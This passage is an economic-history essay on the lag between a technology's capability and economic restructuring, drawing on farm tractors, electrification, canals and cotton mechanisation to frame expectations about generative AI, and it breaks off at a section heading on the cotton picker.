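# How long new technology takes to restructure an economy: lessons from farm machinery, electricity and computing for AI

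## What the lag between capability and restructuring measures

A new technology usually works for a long time before it changes the economy. American farmers kept horses for decades after they could buy tractors, and factory owners bought electric motors long before they rebuilt their factories to suit them. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, has made the length of such delays a practical question again.

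To put a number on the delay, someone has to subtract one date from another, and there are at least four to choose from:

- the capability date, from which the technology does a given task well enough to be useful;
- the date of its first sale in a usable form;
- the date by which most potential users have it;
- the date by which restructuring has happened, meaning a lasting change in how people organise production, which firms do it, and how many people do which work.

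An older scheme, from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, has three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, illustrates it with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago proved in 1942 that a controlled chain reaction was possible (invention). About fifteen years later, the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial power (innovation). Reactors then took more than thirty years to supply a fifth of American electricity (diffusion). Nuclear power moved from invention to innovation relatively quickly, since an analysis of several hundred major innovations, which Grübler cites, found that this step typically took fifteen to forty years.

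The capability date is the hardest of the four to pin down, because a machine can be ready for one task and not for another. Diesel locomotives were already pulling American passenger trains in February 1941, when the Santa Fe railway sent the first main-line diesel freight train from Chicago to Los Angeles. According to Invention & Technology's *The Diesel Revolution*, it made five stops, while steam locomotives needed at least thirty-five stops for water and fuel and nine changes of engine. The lag for diesel is longer if it is measured from the first passenger trains than from this freight run.

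Estimates of how long electric power took to spread through factories can differ by decades, depending on the start and end dates chosen. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, mention two starting points from the literature: 1867, the year of the practical dynamo (a machine that turns motion into electric current), and 1894, which a comparison of electricity with information technology took as the start of the electric era. For possible end dates, David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of power in American manufacturing at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. The lag is 25 years if measured from 1894 to 1919, and 62 years if measured from 1867 to 1929.

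Bekar and colleagues conclude that a technology's starting and ending dates must be somewhat arbitrary, since the technology itself keeps changing (an electronic computer of 1945 had little in common with one of 1960). That seems right, but it matters less if a comparison of two technologies defines the dates the same way for both, which many loose comparisons fail to do.

### Tools, systems and productivity

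Cars show why the third and fourth dates can be so far apart. Cars first replaced riding horses and carriages, and most of that replacement took only about twelve years. This was a tool-level change, in which a new technology does one task inside an arrangement that otherwise stays the same. Once the horses had gone, in the 1930s, growth came from people commuting by car and driving long distances instead of taking the train. Suburbs grew up around the commuting. This was a system-level change, because the technology had changed the arrangement itself.

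Grübler uses a finer scale with four steps: incremental improvements, radical changes in single technologies, changes in whole technology systems along with how they are organised and managed, and changes in clusters of technologies and the institutions around them. According to Grübler, the higher steps will likely take longer. Sales figures for a machine do not show which step an economy has reached, because a car that replaces a carriage and a car that makes a suburb possible each count as one car.

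Much of the extra time goes into complementary investment, which is spending on the other things a technology needs to deliver its full benefit. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, lists roads, filling stations and repair services for the car, and new skills, reorganised operations and sometimes a new business model for businesses in general. These complements can by themselves determine how fast a technology spreads. Grübler observed in 1996 that the United States could in principle replace all its vehicles with zero-emission ones in two to three decades, because nearly all the existing ones would be scrapped by then, but he thought that was too little time to build the energy supply and delivery networks the new vehicles would require.

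Economists often look for system-level change in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Its growth is what remains after subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours worked by 1.5 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent, and that labour receives two thirds of income and capital one third. Labour and capital each account for 1 percentage point of output growth, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). A factory that rearranges its machines and gets more out of the same workers and equipment raises TFP, but a good harvest or a mistake in counting the machines can also raise measured TFP. In American manufacturing, TFP grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and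 then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright attribute the jump partly to electrification and partly to labour market changes that had other causes, so even this large increase doesn't measure the effect of electrification alone.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the term in the 1990s, used it for technologies that spread through most sectors, keep improving, and make invention more productive in the industries that use them. The third trait matters most. Electric motors saved some energy, but the larger gain came when their users designed better factories around them.

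A one-off invention raises productivity growth only while it spreads. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the light bulb. Once everyone has bulbs, productivity growth returns to its old rate, but output per hour stays permanently higher. A general-purpose technology can keep growth up for longer because it sets off further inventions.

Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed a stricter test in 1998. A technology had to have wide scope for improvement and elaboration, apply across a broad range of uses, have potential for use in many products and processes, and strongly complement other existing or future technologies. Their list of technologies that qualified was still long. It included the waterwheel, steam, railways, the internal combustion engine, lasers and the internet, as well as ways of organising work such as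 the factory system and mass production. Another contributor to the same volume nominated chemical engineering. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

Alexander Field, an economic historian, raised a different objection to the concept of general purpose technologies. He argued that the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably enormous effects, while the felt-tipped pen is very general in purpose and hardly matters. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen lacks one of the six characteristics they now use, the absence of close substitutes, and that a category can be useful even if its boundaries are blurred. This addresses the pen example, but they also concede that general purpose technologies differ from others by degree.

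The laser is the more instructive example for the timing of restructuring. It meets all six characteristics of a general-purpose technology and is used everywhere from hospitals to shop tills, yet it caused no great disruption. Bekar and colleagues attribute this to how it fitted into the existing economy. A slump or surge in productivity is inevitable only in the earliest formal models of general-purpose technologies, so calling AI one does not establish how long its effects will take.

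### The S-curve and the 10–90 lag

Plot the share of eventual users who have a technology against time, and the result is usually a stretched S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat near the end. The shape is not peculiar to machines. Grübler finds it in the spread of Cistercian monasteries across medieval Europe. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve,

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

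where Y is use in year t, K is the ceiling that use finally reaches, t₀ is the year in which it passes half of K, and b is the slope. Write p for the share of the ceiling reached so far, Y/K. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(b(t − t₀))

The left side is the odds, the share that has switched divided by the share that has not. On a logistic curve the odds grow at the constant rate b. Taking logarithms gives the year in which use reaches any share p:

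t = t₀ + ln(p / (1 − p)) / b

At 90 percent the odds are 9, and at 10 percent they are 1/9. The time between the two is therefore

10–90 lag = (ln 9 − ln(1/9)) / b = ln 81 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

American canals fit the curve closely. In *Time for a Change*, an earlier working-paper version of the essay, Grübler (1995) estimates a ceiling of about 4,000 miles, a midpoint in 1835 and a 10–90 lag of 31 years. The network peaked at 4,053 miles in 1851. The lag implies a slope, b, of about 0.14, so the odds rose by roughly 15 percent a year. The climb from 1 to 50 percent takes 4.60/b, slightly longer than the climb from 10 to 90 percent. Because the curve is symmetrical, going from 1 to 99 percent takes twice as long as going from 1 to 50.

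The measure has three limitations. It leaves out the time before a technology reaches 10 percent of its eventual use, which for some technologies is most of the wait. It also depends on the ceiling K, which nobody knows while a technology is still spreading, so the 10 percent point can be identified only in retrospect. That is not yet possible for AI. Finally, it usually counts users but not how much they use the technology. Fink and colleagues cite earlier research in which the logistic shape typically disappeared once the measure included intensity of use.

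### How long diffusion has taken

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, collect 10–90 lags from earlier studies. The table combines them with Grübler's figures for cars, canals, railways and roads. All the figures are for the United States.

| What spread | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, depending on the region | 4 to 12 |
| Cars in place of riding horses and carriages | 12 |
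| A group of 21 innovations | 15 |
| Basic oxygen furnaces in steelmaking | over 20 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| High-pressure coal-fired power plants | over 25 |
| Canals | 31 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |
| Railway network | 55 |
| Surfaced roads | 64 |

The group of 21 comes from Boyan Jovanovic and Saul Lach. In the first version of their study, *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1993), they calculated that new products realised only 4.3 percent of their potential market each year.

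The largest sample is Grübler's, with 265 cases. He found that more processes took 15 to 30 years than fell in any other range, though economists, including Manuelli and Seshadri, often cite him as showing that most did. The mean is 41 years and the standard deviation 42, so a long tail of very slow processes pulls the average well above the typical case. The sample includes literacy, infant mortality and changes in job classes as well as machines. It contains few short-lived fashions, which would have made diffusion look faster. It also leaves out inventions that never spread, which Grübler says are the overwhelming majority, so a base rate drawn from it applies only to technologies that succeed.

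Other measures sound similar but time different things. Edwin Mansfield's study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways measured how long each took to spread to half of the firms in its industry. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, gives the range as 0.9 to 15 years, with an average of 7.8, but a firm counted as soon as it had adopted the innovation to any extent. Fink and colleagues estimate how long technologies took to arrive in each of 139 countries, with an average of 41 years. Grübler's mean is also 41 years, but it measures how long diffusion takes once under way rather than the wait before it begins in a country.

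A forecaster who wants a historical default for a successful technology could defend 15 or 40 years, depending on the sample, though neither figure includes the time restructuring takes. David's comparison of the dynamo with the computer is the best-known analogy in this field, but David and Wright caution that two diffusion paths that have matched so far need not go on matching.

### Rival explanations of slow diffusion

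If a new method is profitable, simple theory says that firms should adopt it at once, or nearly so. Economists have offered many reasons why they do not:

- Firms learn a new method by practising it, and Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, describe the historians' view that this learning goes on inside a plant after it has adopted.
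- Owners of serviceable old equipment, and workers with skills specific to it, can do better by keeping it than by switching to something superior.
- Firms cannot easily find out what their rivals know, which is the "information-barrier" hypothesis of *Competitive Diffusion* (1993).
- People who stand to lose resist, as English farm labourers did when they smashed threshing machines in 1830.
- An investment may pay only if others invest too, so everyone waits.
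- Finding the right version of a technology takes time and search.
- Some machines come only in sizes too large for a small farm or firm.
- Potential users differ, so that large or skilled firms gain from adopting early and others gain only later.
- The new technology may simply not be the better buy yet, because its quality is still improving and the labour it saves is still cheap.

Manuelli and Seshadri defend the last of these, using the American farm tractor as their test case. Their model produces an S-shaped curve with no barriers to adoption. In it, farmers maximise profit each year given the wages they pay and the machines available. If Manuelli and Seshadri are right, part of the apparent delay comes from setting the capability date too early. The first version on sale could do the task, but for many buyers it was not yet cheaper than the old method.

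## The farm tractor and the horse, 1910 to 1960

In 1910 American farmers kept more than 21 million horses and 5 million mules, and owned about 1,000 gasoline tractors. By 1960 they had more than 4.5 million tractors and about 3 million horses and mules. Manufacturers first sold tractors in 1902, so the changeover took more than half a century. Most of the evidence suggests it was slow because tractors took a long time to become good enough, although some economic historians argue that farmers were slow to buy a machine that was already good.

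### What a tractor could do, and when

The first gasoline tractors resembled the steam engines that some farmers already used for ploughing. They weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and ran on huge steel wheels or tracks (Steckel and White, *Engines of Growth*, 2012). A farmer could plough and harrow open ground with one, but he could not drive it through a field of growing corn. He could also park it and run a belt from its engine to a stationary machine such as a thresher, which farmers called belt work.

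Manufacturers then made tractors smaller and cheaper. Henry Ford launched the first mass-produced model, the Fordson, in 1917. By then a typical tractor weighed 2,000 to 6,000 pounds and cost less than $1,000. In January 1922 Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395. It could pull ploughs, harrows and grain combines that farmers already had, so a wheat farmer could replace horses with it and change little else.

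Corn and cotton were different because they grow in rows, and farmers had to cultivate (weed between the rows) while the plants were growing. The Fordson sat too low to pass over the plants. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) cites a 1922 study by Gunlogson, which found that tractors of this kind could do 77 percent of field operations for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. Gunlogson estimated that a corn farm needed five or six horses without a tractor and still needed four to six for the jobs a tractor couldn't do, so a farmer who bought a tractor could sell one or two horses at best. Cultivating was a bottleneck, because mechanising the other tasks saved a corn farmer very little until a machine could also cultivate.

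International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment, had begun work on a general-purpose tractor by 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to stop paying for the project, which survived only because the company's president had set aside special funds. Ford had no such project. International Harvester built 214 prototypes of its new tractor, the Farmall, in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground and its wheels could be set to different widths, so it could cultivate as well as plough. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that carried power from the engine to the implement behind the tractor.

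Other improvements dealt with the jobs that remained. Deere introduced a power lift in 1927, which raised the implement at the end of each row. Allis-Chalmers fitted rubber tyres in 1932, which made tractors useful for hauling and for moving between scattered fields. Farmers took up the new designs quickly. General-purpose models rose from 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940, and within six years of the first rubber tyres, 95 percent of new tractors had them. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) concludes that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

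The tractor could plough large, dry fields by 1902, plough an ordinary farm by 1917, cultivate corn by 1925 and haul loads well by 1932. A lag measured from 1902 therefore includes more than twenty years in which a corn farmer could not buy a tractor that could do most of his work.

### More uses as well as more users

Gross argues that tractors spread to more uses as well as more users, and that economists had neglected the uses. Studies of diffusion usually take a technology's possible uses as fixed and ask how quickly people adopt it. He tested his argument with census data on 1,033 counties in the Midwest. Soil and climate largely determine whether a county grows wheat or corn, so he could compare counties where the early tractor suited the main crop with counties where it didn't.

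Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose about 4 percentage points more in counties with 10 percentage points more of their farmland in wheat. The amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. In the 1940s ownership rose fastest in counties that grew little of either crop and mostly produced hay. The results held when Gross controlled for farm size, debt, distance from dealers, New Deal spending and other local conditions.

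The 1940 census also recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor. Among farms with tractors, those in wheat counties were much more likely to have one from before 1930, and those in corn counties to have one from after 1935. This is strong evidence that the new design mattered, because a general improvement in credit or farm incomes would not by itself produce this difference. Mechanical corn harvesters, which needed a tractor, cannot explain much of this difference either. At most 10 percent of Iowa farms had one in 1940, while the share with tractors had risen from 29 to 55 percent in ten years.

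An older explanation was that Corn Belt farmers could not borrow enough to buy tractors. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that farms of 100 acres or more should have had a tractor in 1929, and found that only about half did. But Gross points out that around 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car then, and only 25 percent had a tractor. Farmers in the Dakotas were also leading buyers of tractors in the 1920s, despite a collapse in wheat prices and a wave of foreclosures. Credit surely mattered for some purchases, but it is hard to see why a shortage of it would have held back corn farmers and not wheat farmers.

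Gross used a linear model to estimate how much the late arrival of the general-purpose tractor slowed adoption. It implies that if tractors had spread as readily with corn as with wheat, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930. That would have saved 111 million hours of work a year, equal to about 10 percent of the region's hired farm labour. By 1940 the difference would have nearly disappeared. These projections are rough, but they suggest a delay of about a decade that had little to do with farmers' willingness to adopt.

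Gross also suggests that manufacturers served wheat first because a machine for one use is cheaper to develop than a machine for many, and because wheat farmers already had implements that a tractor could pull. A general-purpose tractor also creates a market for new implements, but its maker does not collect the profits of other firms that sell them, and so has too little incentive to do the research. The near-cancellation of the Farmall fits this account, though it is only one case.

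### Farms that kept both

Most farmers did not exchange their horses for a tractor in one step. Olmstead and Rhode give these figures from the farm census, as percentages of American farms:

| Source of power on the farm | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules only | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both animals and tractors | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractors only | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
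| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

In 1940 about four fifths of the farms that had tractors still had horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode argue that most of these farms kept them because the tractor could not yet do every job. Habit and affection also played a part. Farmers often kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only about 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

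A quarter of farms had neither animals nor tractors, but many of them probably hired a contractor who brought a tractor. This practice was old. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire. Ownership figures therefore understate how many farms used tractors.

They also give a different picture from figures for power:

| Year | Farms with a tractor (%) | Tractors' share of farm horsepower (%) |
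|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 40.0 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 64.8 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 87.7 |
| 1960 (ownership: 1959) | 72.3 | 96.6 |

Interpolation between these census figures indicates that tractors supplied half of all farm horsepower by about 1934, but that half of farms did not own one until about 1951. Horsepower reached the halfway mark earlier because larger farms bought tractors first and a tractor supplied more power than a team of horses. The date when the tractor "took over" therefore differs by about 17 years depending on which measure is used.

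The 10–90 lag depends less on this choice. Tractors' share of horsepower rose from 10 percent just before 1920 to 90 percent in about 1952, a lag of a little over 30 years. The lag for ownership is also a little over 30 years, from about 1926 to 1959, if the ceiling is the 81 percent of farms that had tractors in 1969. That is close to the 31 years for American canals and about twice the 15 years for Jovanovic and Lach's group of 21 innovations.

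### Why the horse stayed competitive

Many studies of the 1920s and 1930s found that a tractor cost about as much to use as a team of horses. Olmstead and Rhode think this shows that the market for horses was working, rather than that the tractor wasn't much better.

A horse is a piece of capital that takes about three years to rear and then works for many more. When demand for horses falls, their number cannot fall quickly, so their price falls instead. Suppose that rearing a horse costs $100 and that competition from tractors pushes the price of a grown one down to $60. Nobody will want to rear another, but a farmer who needs power can now buy a horse for $60, and at that price it may compete with a tractor quite well. We would therefore expect the costs of horses and tractors to be nearly equal while the old stock of horses is being run down, and their near-equality is little evidence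 of which technology will win.

The spread of tractors made horses cheaper to buy and keep. After inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half of what it had been worth in 1915. Tractors also raised farm output and freed land that had grown oats and hay for horses. This pushed down the price of crops, including feed, which was the main expense of keeping a horse.

The effect could cross regions. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had tractors, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920, because farms and cities elsewhere were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California even shipped the horses that they had taken in part exchange to the South, so as to reduce the local supply. Southern farmers thus had a cheaper alternative just as tractors suitable for cotton fields were coming onto the market. (The South had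 other reasons to wait as well, above all the need for hands to pick the cotton.)

Farmers who bought tractors often also took on more land. In a survey in North and South Dakota, 44 percent of buyers had done so, by an average of 139 acres. Using state data from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent, and that tractors in turn made farms larger. Earlier economists, including Clarke, had often calculated the acreage at which a tractor would pay and then counted the farms above it, without accounting for the effect of tractors on farm size.

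Their estimates also give a rough idea of what drove adoption. Larger farms explain about 8 percent of the rise in the log odds of owning a tractor between 1920 and 1960, and the fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explains another 22 percent. Most of the rise appears only as a difference between years, which could reflect better tractors, wider knowledge of them, or any other national change. The estimates are therefore consistent with better design being important but don't establish that it was.

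### Breeders saw the change first

The number of working horses and mules kept rising until 1923. Horse breeders had begun to leave the business several years earlier.

Olmstead and Rhode follow their decisions with a ratio that they jokingly call "Dobbin's q":

q = price of a mature horse / cost of rearing a colt

The name refers to Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of replacing it. Breeding is profitable only when q is above 1, because below that an existing horse costs less than raising a new one. In the example above, q is 0.6. Between 1914 and 1960, a lasting 10 percent fall in q was associated with a fall of roughly 7 to 9 percent in the number of colts relative to the total stock of animals, spread over that year and the next three.

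Stallion records show the same pattern. About half of the states required owners to register stallions offered for breeding. In six important breeding states, registrations of stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s they were typically below a third of their level ten years earlier. The fees were small, so the fall almost certainly means that breeders were giving up breeding. The Department of Agriculture's yearbook for 1931 warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the stock. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

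Horse breeders cut back early partly because of tractors and partly because they were also losing their market in the cities. Cities were replacing their horses with cars and trucks, and the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm horsepower, and tractors made up the rest. Yet only 7.4 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, and animals still supplied 60 percent of farm horsepower in 1930.

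The gap arises because one measure is a flow, which counts only new purchases, and the other is a stock, which counts everything in use. If farmers replace a tenth of their power each year and switch to buying only tractors, the tractor's share of new purchases immediately becomes 100 percent. Its share of the stock is 10 percent after the first year and 41 percent after the fifth, and it passes half only in the seventh. The change takes longer when the old equipment lasts longer. Because stocks change more slowly than flows, figures on new hires may give earlier warning of AI's effects than total employment does.

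Tractors already made up 70 to 85 percent of new investment in the mid-1920s, but they did not reach 70 percent of the stock until about 1942. This comparison somewhat overstates the lag, because Olmstead and Rhode rate tractors by belt power when measuring new investment and by pulling power, which is lower, when measuring the stock. Even if pulling power were only half of belt power, the lag would still be about ten years or more.

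Flow measures can also mislead. The horse's share of new investment rose above its usual range in 1932 and 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, and breeding recovered a little in the mid-1930s, so someone who looked only at those years might have expected the horse to return. The early shift in investment was also a poor guide to when jobs would disappear. Total hours worked on farms were about the same in 1930 as in 1910, and most of the fall came later.

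### A model without frictions

If better machines and cheap horses explain the delay, farmers may have made no mistake by waiting. Manuelli and Seshadri reached this conclusion using a model in which farmers can rent any amount of tractor, horse, land or labour each year and switch at no cost.

Their model uses the actual path of wages, interest rates, crop prices and the costs of buying and running horses and tractors. Tractor quality is harder to observe, so they estimate it from 1,345 observations of the prices and features of tractors sold between 1920 and 1955, assuming that buyers pay more for more valuable features. On this measure, the average tractor's quality more than doubled over the period, while its inflation-adjusted price rose only modestly.

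The cost of using a horse for a year in the model is

cost = p₀ − (1 − δ)p₁ / (1 + r) + c

where p₀ is the price of the horse this year, p₁ its price next year, δ the rate at which it wears out, r the interest rate, and c the cost of feed and veterinary care. The first two terms are what the owner loses by holding the horse for a year. A similar but more complicated formula gives the cost of a tractor, allowing for the arrival of better models.

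Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that tractors and horses are close substitutes, with a 1 percent change in their relative cost shifting their relative use by about 5.5 percent. Tractors are also better substitutes for labour than horses are (elasticities of 1.7 and 1.1), so a rise in wages favours the tractor. Farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractor numbers grew slowly in the years of low wages and fast in the 1940s.

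The model follows the actual number of tractors closely. This is slightly weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test it. They also use five-year averages of prices, which they admit partly substitute for adjustment costs. Still, the close match shows that slow diffusion is not by itself evidence of a barrier.

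Their counterfactuals show which inputs matter:

- With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s.
- With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade, and the shortfall is worst after 1940.
- With horse prices held at their 1910 level, hardly anything changes.

The result for horse prices contradicts Olmstead and Rhode, who thought that cheap horses had delayed the tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation is that a horse's price was a small part of the cost of using it. Under the formula, with interest at 5 percent, a $100 horse that loses a tenth of its value each year costs about $14 a year to hold. Feed and care at $60 a year bring the full cost to $74. If the price of horses halves, the full cost falls to $67, a drop of only about 10 percent.

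But Olmstead and Rhode's argument was about feed as well as horses, and the experiment with horse prices holds feed constant as part of c. If feed and care in the example also became a quarter cheaper, the full cost would fall by 30 percent, to about $52. A change of that size would matter because horses and tractors are such close substitutes. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that the price of horses alone had much effect, but it doesn't cast doubt on the effect of cheap feed.

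The model also takes all these prices as given, so it can show how farmers responded to cheap feed but not whether tractors had made feed cheap, which was Olmstead and Rhode's main point. Olmstead and Rhode never estimate how many years cheap horses and feed added to the changeover. They rely on a sensible mechanism and on prices that moved in the direction it predicts.

The model is less accurate for horses than for tractors. It predicts a much steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than occurred. Olmstead and Rhode's account should help explain the gap, since millions of animals already existed, had few other uses, and could work until they died. The two papers do not seem fully compatible, but they are strongest on different questions. The model uses wages and tractor quality to explain when farmers bought tractors, while Olmstead and Rhode's account uses the durability of the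 old stock to explain why horses remained.

Gross raises a different objection, that a single national measure of quality hides how a Fordson was useful in wheat but nearly useless for cultivating corn, at any price. Manuelli and Seshadri's own estimates lend this some support. They show a row-crop tractor selling for about 3 percent less than an otherwise similar model, so their index counts the row-crop design as a slight reduction in quality. Yet this design opened the Corn Belt to tractors, which shows that price-based measures of quality can miss a new use almost completely.

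The model also does not explain why tractors improved when they did, a question Manuelli and Seshadri deliberately set aside. If International Harvester had cancelled the Farmall in 1921, farmers in the model would have waited longer to adopt tractors, and waiting would still have been sensible. There may therefore have been a serious friction in the manufacturers' research budgets.

### Land, firms and labour

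The tractor's first effect was on land use. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres, 79 million of which fed those on farms. The total fell to 65 million acres by 1930 and 5 million by 1960. Farmers could grow food and fibre for people on the freed cropland, and some 80 million acres of freed pasture went mainly to cattle. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra supply almost certainly lowered farm prices between the wars and added to the pressure for government support.

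The tractor industry also took its lasting shape early, when only about one farm in seven had a tractor. It grew from 6 firms in 1905 to 186 in 1921, and about two thirds of those left within the next three years. By 1929 International Harvester had 60 percent of the market for wheeled tractors and Deere had 21 percent.

Farms and farm work changed later. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1959 tractors were saving 3.44 billion hours of labour a year. This equals 1.72 million workers at 2,000 hours each, or 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment between 1910 and 1960. For the period up to 1944, they use the Department of Agriculture's figures of 940 million hours a year saved in the fields and 760 million in looking after animals. For 1944 to 1959, they assume that tractors were responsible for three quarters of the hours saved before harvest and none of those saved during it. Together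 with a further reduction in animal care, this adds 1.74 billion hours a year.

More than half of this saving came after 1944, roughly two decades after the Farmall went on sale. The estimate is also conservative. If tractors account for all of the hours saved before harvest and a quarter of those saved during it, the total is closer to 2.2 million workers.

Olmstead and Rhode calculate from the same labour figures that, without the tractor, there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, and the average farm would have had 239 acres instead of 297. This assumes that the number of workers per farm would still have been 1.8, its actual level in 1960, which is reasonable because it had changed little in fifty years.

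Steckel and White estimate a much larger effect than Olmstead and Rhode do. They calculate that if farmers had had to go back to horses in 1954, agriculture would have needed 14.4 million full-time workers instead of about 6 million. They put the total benefit of mechanisation at 8 percent of that year's national product. Their estimate is larger mostly because it covers more. They include combines and mechanical corn pickers, and they assume that each acre would have needed as much labour as in 1909, which credits the tractor with labour saved by any other change on the farm. Their figure is better read as a generous estimate for farm mechanisation as a whole, and Olmstead and Rhode's as a low one for the tractor.

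Neither figure measures how many people tractors put out of work. Agriculture's share of the American workforce fell from 33 percent in 1909 to 10 percent in 1954, and some of those workers left because factories and offices paid better. Their departure raised farm wages, which gave the remaining farmers a reason to buy tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri's experiment with wages suggests that farmers would have used fewer tractors if wages had not risen.

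## The mechanical cotton picker and the last unmechanised task

Cotton farmers in the American South bought tractors later than most other American farmers. Workers prepared the land and planted cotton in spring, then thinned and weeded the young plants, and picked the crop in autumn. A tractor could plough and plant and, once the Farmall appeared in the mid-1920s, do some of the weeding between the rows. But no company mass-produced a machine that could pick cotton until 1948. Picking was the bottleneck, and how many pickers a plantation needed in autumn largely determined how many people it kept all year.

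### Why planters kept their tenants

Picking was hard to schedule. Cotton bolls open over two to three months, so pickers went through each field two or three times. Dew and rain limited the hours they could work, and cotton left out in the wet became stained and lost value. Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, report that growers in the dry West had about three times as many hours for picking as planters in the Mississippi Delta. Delta planters also couldn't know in spring which weeks would be dry, so they wanted pickers living beside their fields and used year-long contracts with tenants and sharecroppers to keep them there.

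The economic historian Warren Whatley argued that these contracts kept machinery out. Suppose a plantation needs 20 families to pick its cotton, but with a tractor only 14 to do the spring work. If the planter lets six families go in March, he may not find six others in September. If he keeps all 20 for the year, the tractor saves him little on labour. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, added that when labour became more expensive, the system led landlords to create small tenancies that machines could not work, and that it discouraged invention.

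Before the Farmall, tractors were not built to cultivate row crops such as cotton, so contracts can account only for the delay after its arrival. Corn Belt farmers took up the new design quickly in the 1930s, but Southern planters didn't. The historian Gavin Wright found that Southerners hardly used the available machinery, "least of all in the plantation belt". This is evidence against small landholdings as the explanation, since plantation owners held a lot of land.

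California growers, who hired pickers by the season, mechanised cotton earlier than Southern growers, but the regions differed in more than how they hired labour. Western soil was drier and less weedy, and in 1949 a farm worker in California earned more than twice as much an hour as one in Alabama. In *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization*, Whatley (1987) defended his view against explanations based on cheap labour, small farms and the environment. Cheap labour is the hardest of these to rule out, because places with the most annual contracts also tended to have low wages.

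### The flood of 1927

The Mississippi flood of 1927 gave economists a way to see what planters did when their workers left. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many Black families ended up in relief camps controlled by local planters, where guards beat people who tried to leave. Planters could apply to have "their" labour returned to them, but many families still went north.

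*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. It compares counties flooded in 1927 with unflooded counties in the same state that had looked similar before the flood. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, and it had not recovered by 1970. The value of farm equipment in flooded counties, relative to unflooded ones, was back to its pre-flood level by 1930 and well above it by 1940.

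Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed little of this pattern, so being near a river probably doesn't explain it on its own. The equipment figures include cars and trucks as well as tractors, so they measure farm mechanisation only loosely. Still, the result is good evidence that losing labour can cause mechanisation. Land values did not rise in the flooded counties, which suggests that landowners had not been missing an easy profit by putting off mechanisation. They had profited from cheap labour and bought machines when they lost it.

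These planters bought equipment years before they could buy a picker, so the harvest bottleneck slowed mechanisation without preventing it. Hornbeck and Naidu also conclude that the loss of labour encouraged larger farms, whereas Whatley expected more expensive labour to produce small tenancies. But the flood and the camps also destroyed much of the trust between planters and tenants. If that weakened the annual contracts, the flood removed the obstacle Whatley had described, which may reconcile his argument with their findings.

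### From Rust's prototype to a machine-picked crop

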